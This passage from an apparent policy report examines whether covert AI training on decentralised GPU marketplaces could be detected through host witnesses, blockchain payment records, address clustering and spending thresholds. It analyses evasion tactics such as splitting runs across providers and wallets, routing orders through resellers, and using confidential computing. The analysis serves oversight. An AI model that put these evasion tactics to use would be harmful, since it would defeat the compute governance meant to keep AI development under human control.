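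A developer who insisted on confidential machines would therefore have fewer to choose from, in a market where even ordinary H100s were scarce. On Akash, the order also carries a label requesting confidential computing, so a hundred such orders would stand out as long as few customers use the feature.

The loss of speed seems modest. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, 2024) found little slowdown inside the GPU when running finished models, and traced the main delay to transfers between processor and GPU. Osuri puts the limit for these transfers at about 4 gigabytes a second on Hopper chips. At that speed, moving a 72-billion-parameter model with 32 bits per parameter takes 72 seconds. If a node did this in both directions every 38 minutes, transfers would take about 6% of its time. This is a rough estimate, since Zhu and colleagues did not measure training.

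Ordinary customers have good reasons to want confidential computing. Osuri mentions hospitals with patient records and companies whose models are trade secrets. The AI company Cohere sells a confidential service in which, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, neither Cohere nor the owner of the machine can read a customer's questions and answers. A request for confidential computing is therefore weak evidence of anything illegal, and banning it would make many legitimate jobs less safe.

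### What the developer risks

Hosts can be anonymous as well as renters, so a covert developer may not know who owns the machines it rents. The owner could be a competitor or an investigator. Targon's hosts are anonymous and unverified by design. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* notes that Vast.ai generally shows renters where a machine is but not which company runs it.

The host of an ordinary machine could copy the model, and Lium tells renters not to put proprietary models on such machines. Spreading the work over more hosts increases the risk of theft when every node holds a full copy, because any one of the hosts could take it. Someone who stole the model would also have evidence that the training run existed.

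A host might also leave mid-run or do less work than the renter paid for. Super Protocol automatically orders a replacement when a machine goes offline, but the developer still has to restore the work. Someone who rents a whole server can choose the software and test the server's speed, so cheating is less of a problem for them than for networks that reward hosts for completed tasks. It still matters to a developer who cannot easily complain.

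A renter can check a host's work by repeating some of it on another machine. If the host fakes a share f of its tasks and the renter repeats k tasks chosen at random, the chance of repeating at least one fake is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If the host fakes 10% of its tasks, repeating 30 gives a 96% chance.

The harder part is comparing the results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A GPU does many additions in parallel and does not always combine them in the same order. Results can therefore differ slightly even on identical equipment with identical software, as *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) points out, so a bit-for-bit comparison could reject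 honest work.

They tested a statistical check for chatbots instead. A trusted machine answers the same question as the host, and software scores how similar the two answers are in meaning. The check accepts the host's answer if the score is at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was right 76.5% of the time, with 66.9% precision and 81.8% recall. These figures imply that it rejected 18% of answers from the correct model and accepted about 27% of all other answers.

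Many of the mistakes probably involved a host using a smaller model than it should have. In a preliminary trial, Boniardi and colleagues compared answers from two models of different sizes and got a score of 0.557, about the same as for two answers from one model. Unrelated text scored around 0.05, so the check is good at catching nonsense but often misses a smaller model. Its designers also proposed having three hosts answer every question instead of relying on a trusted machine, but they didn't test this version, which would at least triple the computing.

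They also tried to fingerprint a model by training it to give a set reply to a secret phrase, so that the reply would show which model a host was running. The exact reply came back in only 9 of 60 attempts.

None of these error rates applies directly to training. During training, the developer can also test whether a node's update improves the model's predictions on text it has not seen, and leave out updates that make those predictions worse.

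Networks back up such checks with financial incentives. Hosts on io.net can lose their deposits. On Lium, independent participants called validators score the performance of hosts' GPUs and distribute token rewards accordingly. But penalties only deter misconduct that can be detected, and a host who copies a model may leave no trace. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would prevent such copying without special hardware. Boniardi and colleagues cite an estimate that this would cost $5,000 for each word fragment a chatbot produces, about 500,000 times too expensive to be practical.

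### Whether a witness would come forward

A scattered training run would need about 99 eight-GPU servers for 90 days to match a data-centre run of 10^24 FLOP. If each server had a different host, and each host had an independent chance p of recognising and reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − (1 − p)^99. That is 63% if p is 1%, and 9% if p is 0.1%. Matching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,700 servers, and the chance of a report would then be 82% even if p were 0.1%.

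The formula overstates the overseer's chances, because one host often owns many servers and hosts tend to share the same reasons for not looking. Confidential computing could also lower p for all hosts at once. The value of p may already be far below 0.1%, because AI training is a normal and usually legal use of these machines. A host who recognised a training job would still have to realise that it was part of something much larger, suspect that it broke a rule, and know whom to tell. Rewards for whistleblowers might change this, but today the fourth premise looks plausible for hosts, though less so for an operator that handles a hundred servers for one customer.

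An authority could put its own machines on a marketplace instead of waiting for a host to come forward. If it owned 1% of the suitable servers and a developer picked 99 at random, the same formula gives a 63% chance that the developer would rent at least one of the authority's servers. The authority might need legal permission to inspect the job, and on a confidential machine it could not read the model. It would still see the addresses its server contacted, and might be able to trace them to other parts of the run.

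## What the blockchain records about a rental

A covert developer has to pay for the machines even if no host looks at the job. The fifth premise is that these payments do not reveal the run. Testing that premise requires knowing what outsiders can read on a blockchain, what stays in private records, and how investigators link an address to a person.

Most cryptocurrency payments are pseudonymous, though people often call them anonymous. A payment is anonymous if nothing connects it to anything else the payer does, as when someone drops coins into a vending machine. A pseudonymous payment shares an address with the payer's other payments, so once an investigator ties a name to the address, the name applies to its whole history. A renter can use many addresses but has to fund each one, and those transfers are usually public too.

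### One record field by field

Akash makes more information public than the other services described so far. *Mainnet 8*, Horn's post about a software upgrade in November 2023, reproduces the record of a host's bid to rent out one GPU. Horn shortened the addresses, which appear in full on the ledger.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Address ending in "cdu" | The renter |
| Provider | Address ending in "3el" | The host |
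| Deployment number | 13759787 | By default, the number of the latest block when the renter placed the order |
| Created at | Block 13759790 | The host bid three blocks later, after about 18 seconds |
| GPU | One Nvidia A100 | The hardware on offer |
| Processor, memory, storage | One core, 1 gigabyte, 1 gigabyte | The rest of the machine |
| Price | 1,432.74 millionths of an AKT per block | About 0.86 AKT an hour |
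| State | Closed | The bid is no longer open |
| Settled at | Block 13759932 | The host's deposit was settled about 14 minutes after the bid |

This rental had only one gigabyte of memory, and training a large model takes far more, so it was probably a test or a small job. Bids before the upgrade did not include the GPU model, so older records are less informative.

This bid may never have become a lease. When a renter accepts a bid, the lease keeps the bid's identifier, according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* Anyone can therefore look up the two parties, the hardware and the price behind a lease.

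Dividing the total paid on a lease by the price per block gives the lease's length in blocks. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* includes a sample bid of 0.0085 ACT per block, which comes to $5.10 an hour. If a lease at that price has paid out 3,672 ACT, it has run for 432,000 blocks, or 30 days.

The ledger does not contain the renter's name or internet address. The manifest, the file with the job's instructions, appears there only as a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file. An investigator who obtained a manifest from a host could check it against the hash, but nobody can work out the manifest from the hash alone.

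Hosts are easier to find than renters. A host's public profile can list its region, city and data centre, and renters need a web address to reach the machine. Hosts write these profiles themselves, so the details may be wrong.

Searching the records takes little effort and does not require a wallet. Akash Network's *Queries and Transactions* lists commands that return every deployment under an address, the address's balance, or all the leases of one host. An authority that knew a renter's address could list every machine rented under it, wherever the hosts were, without asking a court or a company.

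### How the form of payment changes the record

When a renter on Akash exchanges AKT for credit, the ledger records the purchase as a separate entry. In Akash Network's design, this entry lists the address that supplied the AKT, the account that received the credit, the amounts of AKT and credit, and the exchange rate. The payer and the account holder can be different, for example when a company pays for a project's account.

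Renters tend to buy credit in bulk. The design document's example assumes that they keep about a week's worth, so one purchase may pay for several leases. An investigator can still separate the leases, because the blockchain records each payment to a host with the lease's identifier. The credit is also non-transferable, so it can't pass through other accounts between purchase and lease. If a service sold credit for tokens but kept its customers' usage off-chain, outsiders would see only the purchase.

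When an io.net customer buys credit with USDC, the blockchain records the transfer from the customer's wallet, including the amount, the time and the receiving address. Someone who recognises that address can tell that the customer paid io.net. Only io.net's own records show whether the money bought one H100 for a month or a hundred gaming cards for a day.

If the customer pays by card instead, nothing about the purchase has to appear on a blockchain. The blockchain may show the tokens that io.net pays to hosts, but those payments do not identify the customer.

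Paying by card on Akash combines an ordinary web account with a blockchain record. Akash Network's *Console Air Onboarding* explains that customers of the ordinary website sign in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account, and Akash manages the escrow for them. The website uses their money to buy AKT and turns it into credit, so the lease still appears on the ledger. The design document also allows the ledger entry to include a card receipt number, which Akash could use to match the entry to a particular payment.

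Akash has to keep records of these customers to bill them. Murty's *Billing & Usage Analytics in Akash Console & API* describes pages where card customers can download receipts and see their spending by week, month or year. Wallet users could already follow their transfers on a *block explorer*, a website that displays the ledger.

| How the renter pays | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| AKT from a wallet, on Akash | Purchase of credit; both parties' addresses; hardware, price and duration | The exchange that sold the AKT may know the renter's name; the host has the manifest |
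| Card, on Akash | The same lease details, under an account that Akash manages | The card issuer knows the cardholder; Akash has the login, receipts and usage |
| USDC, on io.net | Sender, recipient, amount and time | io.net knows the hardware and hours; the exchange that sold the USDC may know the name |
| Card, on io.net | Token payments to hosts | The card issuer knows the cardholder; io.net knows the hardware and hours |

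Wallet payments appear to be the exception on Akash's website. Akash Network's *Console Split*, which proposes a separate application for wallet users, says they account for "a small fraction of actual spend". That figure covers only the website, and renters can also use Akash through other software. Wallet features were due to move to the new application, Console Air, on 18 May 2026. Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air* notes that users can run the application themselves, so Akash may have no customer file on them.

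### How investigators put a name to an address

An investigation usually begins with a suspicious address. Analysts look for other addresses that probably belong to the same owner, then trace the funds backwards and forwards to a business that verifies its customers' identities. For an Akash renter, this might be the exchange that sold the AKT. The authorities can then demand the customer's records with a subpoena or a similar legal order.

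The exchange's records often matter more than the ledger. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) describes an Indian exchange that noticed a group of customers who deposited USDT, a dollar stablecoin, sold it at once and withdrew rupees to their bank accounts. Their IP addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several used the same devices.

The exchange could not reach these customers by phone, but it reached 21 of them through a messaging service. India's financial intelligence unit found that Indians working in scam centres were sending their wages home. Six of the customers were on a list of travellers who had failed to return, and 241 locations that users shared were in or around known scam compounds. The blockchain contained none of this identifying information.

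Stablecoin issuers can see every transfer of their coin on public blockchains and can freeze a suspect's balance, but AKT has no such issuer. A freeze can help because the wallet's holder may have to come forward to get the money back. The issuer has to act before the renter pays for GPU time, because after that the coins belong to somebody else.

### How reliable address grouping is

Most research on address grouping concerns Bitcoin. A Bitcoin payment can draw on coins at several addresses, and the spender needs the key to each. Analysts therefore assume that addresses that pay together belong to one owner. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) attributes the success of this simple rule partly to users reusing addresses and combining coins when they don't need to, and partly to very large groups that much of the traffic passes through.

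A second set of rules is for identifying the change from a payment. If someone holds a coin worth 1 bitcoin and pays 0.3, the remaining 0.7, less a fee, usually goes to another address that the payer controls. An outsider sees two receiving addresses and has to guess which one belongs to the payer. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested many such rules on transactions where the right answer was known. The table gives four of its results. The last column is a calculation that assumes one payment address and one change address per transaction.

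| Rule for finding the change | Change addresses found | Payments mistaken for change | Correct when the rule gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The round amount is the payment (loose version) | 46.7% | 1.2% | 97% |
| The round amount is the payment (strictest version) | 10.7% | 0.1% | 99% |
| The change keeps the payer's pattern in *locktime*, a technical setting | 30.7% | 0.3% | 99% |
| The change keeps the payer's pattern in the number of recipients | 28.3% | 12.9% | 69% |

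The better rules are usually right when they identify a change address, but each misses more than half of the change addresses. Even a rule that makes false links in only 1.2% of transactions produces about 12 in every 1,000, and a single false link can merge the entire histories of two strangers.

A study of Cardano, another blockchain where payments combine separate coins, probably had a similar problem. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) used two rules to group addresses. Applied separately, they produced 19.2 million and 18.5 million groups, but together they produced only 8.8 million. The paper suggests that some unusually large groups may contain false links, since some software lets several people sign one transaction, and an address can combine one user's payment key with another's account for earning rewards. The number of groups alone can't show how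 many of the links were correct.

Commercial analysts can reduce false accusations by leaving doubtful addresses unnamed. *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021) used data from Chainalysis, then the leading company in this field, and reports that the company tries to minimise false links. Addresses that could not be tied to a single entity were kept separate and unnamed in the dataset. As a result, one person's addresses may look unrelated.

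According to FATF, the companies also sort addresses into different categories, which makes their results hard to compare. When FATF tried to measure how much money moves directly between self-hosted wallets, the companies' data differed too much for it to give a definitive figure.

US courts have nevertheless accepted this kind of evidence. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), agents identified a group of Bitcoin addresses belonging to an illegal website and subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for information on customers who had paid the site. A federal appeals court ruled that the agents needed no warrant for either the public ledger or the exchange's records. In *United States v. Sterlingov*, a 2024 trial over a service that mixed customers' bitcoins, the defence challenged the reliability of Chainalysis's software. The judge admitted the evidence, and the jury convicted the defendant.

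Error rates measured on Bitcoin are a poor guide to Akash. Akash keeps one running balance per account, much as a bank does, so an ordinary payment does not combine coins from several addresses or produce change. To link accounts, analysts would have to rely on other signs, such as whether the accounts receive money from the same wallet, rent machines at the same times or cash out at the same exchange. These signs can be persuasive, but a business that manages accounts for many customers would produce some of them too.

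### What makes tracing harder

Self-hosted wallets slow investigators down, partly because a user can create new addresses for free and abandon old ones. Transfers between these addresses remain visible, so investigators usually have more transactions to trace and fewer names to connect to them.

Moving money from one blockchain to another makes it harder to trace, because each ledger records only its own side of the transfer and analysts have to match the payment that leaves one with the payment that appears on the other. Swapping currencies also makes tracing harder, but investigators can still succeed. In a Canadian case that FATF describes, a drug network bought the cryptocurrency ether at a regulated exchange, swapped it for stablecoins without identity checks and passed the money through a shell company. Canada's financial intelligence unit still helped the police trace the network.

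*Mixing services* pool many users' money before paying it out, which hides whose money went where. *Privacy coins* hide details such as the sender or the amount on the ledger itself. The trail can also lead to the wrong person if someone buys cryptocurrency or GPU time for somebody else, because the exchange may have verified only the middleman's name. Informal brokers who trade outside the exchanges also make buyers hard to identify when they keep poor records or none.

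Criminals use these methods on a large scale. FATF cites a Chainalysis estimate that illicit cryptocurrency transactions totaled $154 billion in 2025, with stablecoins making up 84%. The estimate includes only transactions that analysts had already linked to crime, so the real total could be higher.

Authorities recover much less than they trace. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit and moved it through mixing services, several blockchains and more than 125,000 wallets. By June, only 3.8% (about $55 million) had been recovered, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*.

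Freezes can also prompt criminals to change their methods. In its July update on cryptocurrency rules, FATF (2026) describes a stablecoin issuer that froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group. Authorities found that the group had laundered at least $4 billion. The group responded to the freeze by launching its own dollar stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

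For an authority looking for a covert developer, identifying the developer matters more than recovering the money. Investigators attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea even though most of the money was gone. But they knew exactly which payment to start from because Bybit had lost the money, and nobody has a comparable reason to report a rental that went smoothly.

### The travel rule

The *travel rule* is the main international attempt to keep names attached to cryptocurrency payments. FATF applied it to cryptocurrency in 2019. When one exchange sends money to another, it must send specified details of the sender and the recipient with the payment. Both exchanges keep this information and can give it to the authorities.

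More jurisdictions are adopting the travel rule. By June 2025, when FATF (2025) published its sixth update, 85 of the 117 jurisdictions that answered its survey had passed a travel rule law. In 2026, 91 of 109 had passed one, and another 11 were working on one. The share rose from 73% to 83%, partly because fewer jurisdictions answered.

Enforcement is less advanced. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 (60%) had not yet issued findings, given orders or taken any other supervisory action on compliance, although the summary of the same FATF update gives the share as "almost half". FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new for supervisors to have done more.

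Even full enforcement would leave the middle of an Akash rental uncovered. Consider a renter who pays from a self-hosted wallet:

1. The renter buys AKT at a regulated exchange, which checks their identity.
2. The exchange sends the AKT to the renter's own wallet. FATF expects it to collect the details of the sender and recipient, but there is no second business to pass them to.
3. The renter exchanges the AKT for credit and rents a machine. No exchange takes part, so nobody has to collect or send any names.
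4. The host turns its earnings into AKT and sells them at another exchange, which knows the host but not the renter.

The rule does not apply beyond the self-hosted wallet because FATF places duties on intermediaries, and a direct transfer between two self-hosted wallets has no intermediary. The first exchange can monitor later transfers from its customer's wallet, but it can see less as the money passes through more wallets.

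Of the 66 jurisdictions that gave FATF a risk rating for such transfers, 58 rated them high risk. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collected and assessed data on how common the transfers were.

Some exchanges operate from countries with weak rules and actively seek customers elsewhere, and FATF found that some lower their identity checks to attract business. A renter who bought AKT from such an exchange might have no reliable name on file even at the first step. About a third of jurisdictions (39 of 114) require at least some exchanges based abroad to register with them.

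### How this compares with a bank payment

When a developer rents the same GPUs from an ordinary cloud company and pays by bank transfer, the bank has checked the developer's identity, and its record gives both parties' names, the amount and the date. Normally only the banks and the two parties can see this record. An investigator needs legal authority to get it and has to know which bank to ask, and a request to a foreign bank may take months.

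Anyone in any country can read the record of an Akash lease within seconds of its creation, and nobody can delete it unnoticed. The record includes the type of GPU, which bank records usually lack. But it contains no names, and no business has a duty to monitor the payment, whereas a bank must monitor its customers' accounts and report suspicious transfers.

Bank records and the ledger therefore suit different investigations. If the authorities already suspect a company, its bank records will show whom it has paid, while the ledger is of little use until they learn which addresses the company controls. If they have no suspect, they can search Akash's ledger for unusually large rentals, which they could not do with the world's bank records. They would then have to find out who was behind the address. When the renter has paid by card, Akash's customer records can link the address to the renter.

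## Whether payments would reveal a covert training run

The fifth premise, that the payments do not reveal the run, combines three questions: whether the total spending looks unusual, whether the payments belong to one buyer, and whether that buyer is training a model. An investigator can often answer the first from payment records, and sometimes the second. The records almost never show what the machines were doing, so the third requires other evidence.

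### How the bill compares with what the networks earn

At the rental prices of late November 2026, a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $20 million in one data centre, or $88 million if the GPUs are scattered and the model has to be equally good. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs $2 million to $5 million. Whether such sums stand out depends on how much a network's other customers spend.

Trade sources can be misleading about how much business Akash does. Noda's *Aethir's 94-Country GPU Cloud*, a post on a blockchain company's blog, gives a figure of $4.3 million a year. Javed's *Akash*, the network's own review of 2025, gives $3,154,814 for that year and $1,384,554 for 2024. Business then slowed, and according to TokenPost, renters paid only $253,250 for leases in the first quarter of 2026, or about $1 million a year at that pace.

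The table compares the cost of a 90-day run with one quarter's turnover at three networks. Akash's figure comes from payments on its ledger, while the other two come from the companies' own claims. The io.net figure is a quarter of the annual rate of more than $20 million that Own Your Mind cites for early 2025.

| Network | Turnover in a quarter | 10^24 FLOP ($2–5 million) | 10^25 FLOP ($20–88 million) |
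|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | $253,250 (early 2026) | 8 to 20 times the turnover | 79 to 350 times |
| io.net | About $5 million (early 2025) | 40% to 100% | 4 to 18 times |
| Aethir | $39.9 million (third quarter of 2025) | 5% to 13% | 50% to 220% |

Any of these runs would stand out clearly on Akash. The cheapest version of the 10^25 run costs about $222,000 a day, while the network's highest daily revenue in 2025 was a little over $13,000. At that rate, the buyer would spend in just over a day what all of Akash's customers spent in three months in early 2026. Even a 10^24 run in one place, at about $22,000 a day, would exceed the 2025 record every day it ran.

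Individual leases would also look unusual. The average lease on Akash cost $25 in 2025, while renting a server with eight H100s for 90 days costs about $51,000, roughly 2,000 times as much.

The purchase might also move the price of AKT, because the network buys AKT on the open market whenever a customer pays for computing. TokenPost puts the value of all AKT in circulation at the end of March 2026 at about $131 million, so a $20 million bill would equal about 15% of that. Hosts would offset some of the effect by selling AKT when they cashed out. Traders watch for this kind of demand and can follow the network's on-chain activity in the public charts in Blockworks' *Akash*.

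Akash's records are the easiest for outsiders to search, but a covert training run is unlikely to take place there. Akash had only a few hundred GPUs in early 2026, so it is one of the networks least able to supply the machines.

A buyer could hide more easily among Aethir's customers. Aethir (2025) reports revenue of $28.5 million, $32.7 million and $39.9 million for the first three quarters of 2025. A buyer who spent $2 million or even $5 million in the third quarter would look like another good customer. A $20 million order would equal half of that quarter's revenue, and Aethir's staff could hardly overlook it. Noda reports that Aethir has more than 150 active clients, who would have spent an average of about $266,000 each in the third quarter.

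Aethir also says it delivered 340 million compute hours in that quarter, which works out to revenue of about 12 cents an hour. An H100 cost at least $1.70 an hour at the time, so most of those hours must have been on much weaker hardware, or Aethir counts hours differently. At $1.70 an hour, the entire quarter's revenue would have paid for about 10,600 H100s running around the clock, fewer than the 13,700 needed for a scattered run matching 10^25 FLOP. An order that large would stand out even more in Aethir's hardware records than in its accounts.

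Estimates of Render's revenue differ too much to be useful. Aethir, a competitor, puts it at about $18.5 million for the third quarter of 2025, while Own Your Mind estimates about $1 million for the whole year, based on the tokens that Render took out of circulation.

A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore stand out on all three networks in the table, and one of 10^24 would stand out on Akash and probably io.net. Outsiders could see the spike directly only on Akash. On io.net and Aethir, the company would have to notice and report it.

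### Spreading the purchase over networks, time and addresses

A buyer who splits an order among several networks makes up a smaller share of each one's turnover. Suppose an overseer looks into any customer who accounts for more than 10% of a network's quarterly turnover. Based on the table, a buyer could spend about $25,000 on Akash, $500,000 on io.net and $4 million on Aethir without exceeding that threshold, or about $4.5 million in total. That would pay for most versions of a 10^24 run, but only if Aethir supplied nearly all of the computing, and Aethir asks for contact details before renting to anyone. The same $4.5 million would pay for less than a quarter of the cheapest 10^25 run.

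The limit disappears if the buyer also uses ordinary cloud companies, whose turnover is far larger. Those companies usually ask for a bank card or an invoice address, so the buyer would give up some of the anonymity that made token payment attractive.

Taking longer also makes the spending less conspicuous. By the efficiency estimate used earlier, a scattered run matching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $63 million over 360 days, or $175,000 a day instead of nearly $1 million. That is still 13 times Akash's record day, and the total equals about 40% of Aethir's quarterly revenue for four quarters. A run matching 10^24 FLOP would need about 140 GPUs for a year and cost about $3.6 million, or $10,000 a day. That is less than Akash's best day in 2025, but more than three times its daily average in early 2026.

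Splitting payments across many addresses would not hide the jump in total spending from anyone watching Akash as a whole. It would make it harder to tell whether a single buyer was responsible, because analysts would first have to link the addresses.

Analysts could start with the number of machines rented. Akash had an average of 583 active leases in early 2026. A scattered run matching 10^24 FLOP would add about 99 eight-GPU servers, and one matching 10^25 would add about 1,700, nearly three times the network's average number of leases. If a hundred new addresses began renting eight-GPU servers in the same month, an analyst would have good reason to suspect a single buyer, though a popular new product could also attract a hundred separate customers.

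If the buyer uses several networks and a different address on each, the public records are much less useful, because io.net's records do not show what hardware a payment bought. An investigator could connect the purchases only through the exchange, bank or wallet that funded them all.

### What else a large bill could mean

Even if a single buyer is confirmed to be renting hundreds of GPUs, the buyer may have an ordinary reason. The most common reason is probably *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. The operator of a popular chatbot can rent the same servers for as many months as a training run would take, at the same price.

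One inference service can dominate a small network. In early 2026, Akash's own service, AkashML, processed 1.7 billion word fragments a day for customers of OpenRouter, a website that passes developers' requests to many providers (Javed). At $2 per million fragments, the lowest price in the 2025 review, this would bring in $3,400 a day, compared with Akash's average lease revenue that quarter of about $2,800 a day. The actual price may have been lower, but a second such service could plausibly double the network's turnover without any training taking place.

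Resellers also make large purchases that an outsider could mistake for one company's project. Axe Compute, a Nasdaq-listed company, sells businesses contracts for computing on Aethir's machines, according to Aethir's *Axe Compute's AI Infrastructure Play* (2026). In August 2026, Axe claimed more than $3 billion in signed contracts, but its second-quarter revenue was $3.2 million (OpenCapital's *Axe Compute Inc. AGPU Q2 2026 earnings* (2026)).

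If Axe delivered $3 billion of computing over five years, it would have to buy up to $150 million worth each quarter, almost four times Aethir's entire revenue in late 2025. A $20 million training run would then be much easier to overlook. The run could also reach Aethir as part of Axe's order, and then only Axe would know who the customer was.

Large purchases of a token may have nothing to do with computing. Noda reports that Predictive Oncology committed $344 million to a reserve of ATH, Aethir's token. An investment like this would trigger an alarm based on token purchases. Purchases of Akash's credit would trigger fewer false alarms because holders can spend it only on computing.

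Some hosts may also rent from themselves. Where a network pays a bonus for each dollar of rental, a host could pose as a customer, pay for its own machine and collect the bonus. The host would profit whenever the bonus exceeded the fees. This possibility is inferred from the incentives. There is no well-documented case at the marketplaces discussed here, but people did register a large number of fake GPUs to collect rewards from io.net. On the ledger, self-rental would look like a customer who rents steadily and strongly prefers one host.

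Counting orders would work even less well than counting dollars. Orders on Akash rose by 466% in 2025, to 3.1 million, while leases rose by 2%. New leases equaled about 4% of orders, down from 22% the year before. Javed attributes the growth in orders to AI agents, programs that rent machines for short tasks. She also mentions a spam attack in March 2025, which may account for part of it.

### An illustrative calculation of false alarms

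How much these innocent explanations matter depends on how rare covert runs are. Suppose N customers make large purchases in a year and C of them are covert developers. An alarm catches a share d of the covert developers and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. The share of alarms that are correct is

C × d / (C × d + (N − C) × f).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are about 1,000 lawful customers and one covert developer (N = 1,000, C = 1), and that the alarm catches 90% of covert developers and flags 5% of lawful customers. On average it would produce about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

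Evidence about the machines can help show whether they are being used to train AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processors are. In cloud data centres that cooperated, the software was 95% accurate across ten types of model.

This calculation assumes this means the software recognises 95% of training jobs and mistakes 5% of other jobs for training. It also assumes that 10 of the 50 wrongly flagged customers are training models lawfully, while the other 40 run chatbots or resell computing. On average, the software would then flag about 9.5 of the lawful developers, 2 of the other customers and 0.86 covert developers. About 7% of the remaining alarms, or one in 14, would be correct. Most of the false alarms would be for companies training models lawfully.

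Twelve companies are few enough to investigate one by one, for example by asking for their licences or the notifications they have sent to regulators. But 95% is probably too optimistic for a covert run. Ansari notes that accuracy falls when training is split among providers, and that nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work. Nobody has published false-alarm rates for alarms based on power use alone.

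If a developer splits the bill among many small accounts, an overseer has to lower the threshold to include them. If 100,000 customers fell above the lower threshold, the same 5% error rate would flag 5,000 lawful ones, too many to investigate individually.

### What happened with two hosting companies

No authority is known to have uncovered a secret training run by following cryptocurrency payments. The closest cases involve *bulletproof hosting* companies, which rent servers to criminals and help them avoid the police. In 2025, the US Treasury and its partners sanctioned two such companies based in Russia, Zservers and Aeza Group.

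The payment trail is clearest for Aeza. On 1 July 2025, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* announced sanctions on the company, two affiliates and four of its leaders. The sanctions also covered one address on Tron, a blockchain often used for stablecoins. The address had received more than $350,000, according to Chainalysis figures in The Block's *OFAC sanctions Tron-based crypto address linked to Russian bulletproof hosting service provider* (2025).

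A scattered training run matching 10^24 FLOP would involve about 14 times that sum, so analysts would have many payments to study. But the Aeza wallet belonged to the seller. Blockchain.News reports that it had links to dark web vendors and to transactions on a gaming platform, and that Aeza's payment arrangements made customers' deposits hard to trace. An investigator looking for a covert developer would need to trace those deposits.

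Most of what exposed Aeza came from sources other than payments. TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* (2025) describes how criminals used Aeza's servers to run programs that steal passwords and other data, with American defence and technology companies among their targets. Aeza also hosted BlackSprut, an online drug market. One of Aeza's leaders was under arrest over BlackSprut by early April, three months before the American sanctions, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security company Silent Push had identified Aeza as a bulletproof host early that year and tracked it by its internet addresses.

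On 20 July, less than three weeks after the sanctions, Silent Push saw some of Aeza's internet addresses begin moving to a British company called Hypercore. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November as a front for Aeza (Cybersecurity Dive). A 90-day training run that began on the day of the move would have finished in October, before Hypercore was sanctioned.

The case against Zservers also relied heavily on evidence about servers. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the company on 11 February 2025 for supporting LockBit, a group that locks victims' files and demands a ransom. Tech Monitor reports that investigators had linked the company's servers to LockBit and to attacks with four other kinds of ransomware. Some of this evidence dates from 2022, at least two years before the sanctions. CyberScoop's *U.S. sanctions bulletproof hosting provider for supplying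 LockBit infrastructure* adds that Zservers had longstanding links to criminal forums.

The UK government (2025) eventually listed six Zservers employees and XHOST Internet Solutions, which TRM Labs' *US, UK and Australia Target Zservers and LockBit Affiliates* identifies as Zservers' British front company.

Both investigations had advantages that a search for a covert training run would lack. Ransomware has victims, who call the police and hand over their machines. A hosting company that serves criminals has to advertise to them, and it stays in business for years. A covert developer needs no customers, harms nobody during training and may finish within months. Investigators could still use the payment records afterwards to help punish the developer, but by then the model would already exist.

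### Whether splitting a run defeats investigators

Kryś and colleagues expect compute structuring (splitting a training run among providers) to be hard to detect unless providers share information. Ansari explains that cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer uses and for how long, but each company's records cover only its own customers.

Ansari describes a proposal by the policy researchers Egan and Heim under which every provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours. If the warning came at a quarter of that, a single provider would raise it after about 174,000 hours. A developer who divided the work equally among ten providers would use 69,400 hours at each, and none of them would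 raise it.

If all ten providers sent their totals to one authority, it could add them up only if it knew that the ten accounts belonged to the same customer. If the customer used a different wallet address with each provider, the records would have no identifier in common. Sharing information therefore helps only if providers also check identities or someone can link the wallets.

The counterargument is that investigators can trace spending on this scale by ordinary financial means. A developer can split a $20 million bill among ten providers, but the money still comes from investors or a parent company, sits in a bank and passes through an exchange that converts it into tokens. The bank and the exchange have to verify their customer's identity and report suspicious transactions. An investigator with a court order could get their records and add up the payments without asking any GPU provider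 for help.

Banks have long dealt with the same trick. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers try to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. This is called *structuring*, and it is a crime in itself. Banks don't have to share information with each other to detect it, because they all report to FinCEN, which can combine their reports, whereas GPU providers have no such central office to report to.

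These two arguments apply at different stages of an investigation. Once the authorities suspect a particular company, its bank and exchange records would probably show how much it spent on computing, even if it used many providers. An informant inside the company could prompt that suspicion. Without a suspect, the authorities need a pattern to search for, and a technology company that buys tokens with its investors' money does not resemble a money launderer. The exchange may check the customer's name, find that the funds are lawful and see nothing to report.

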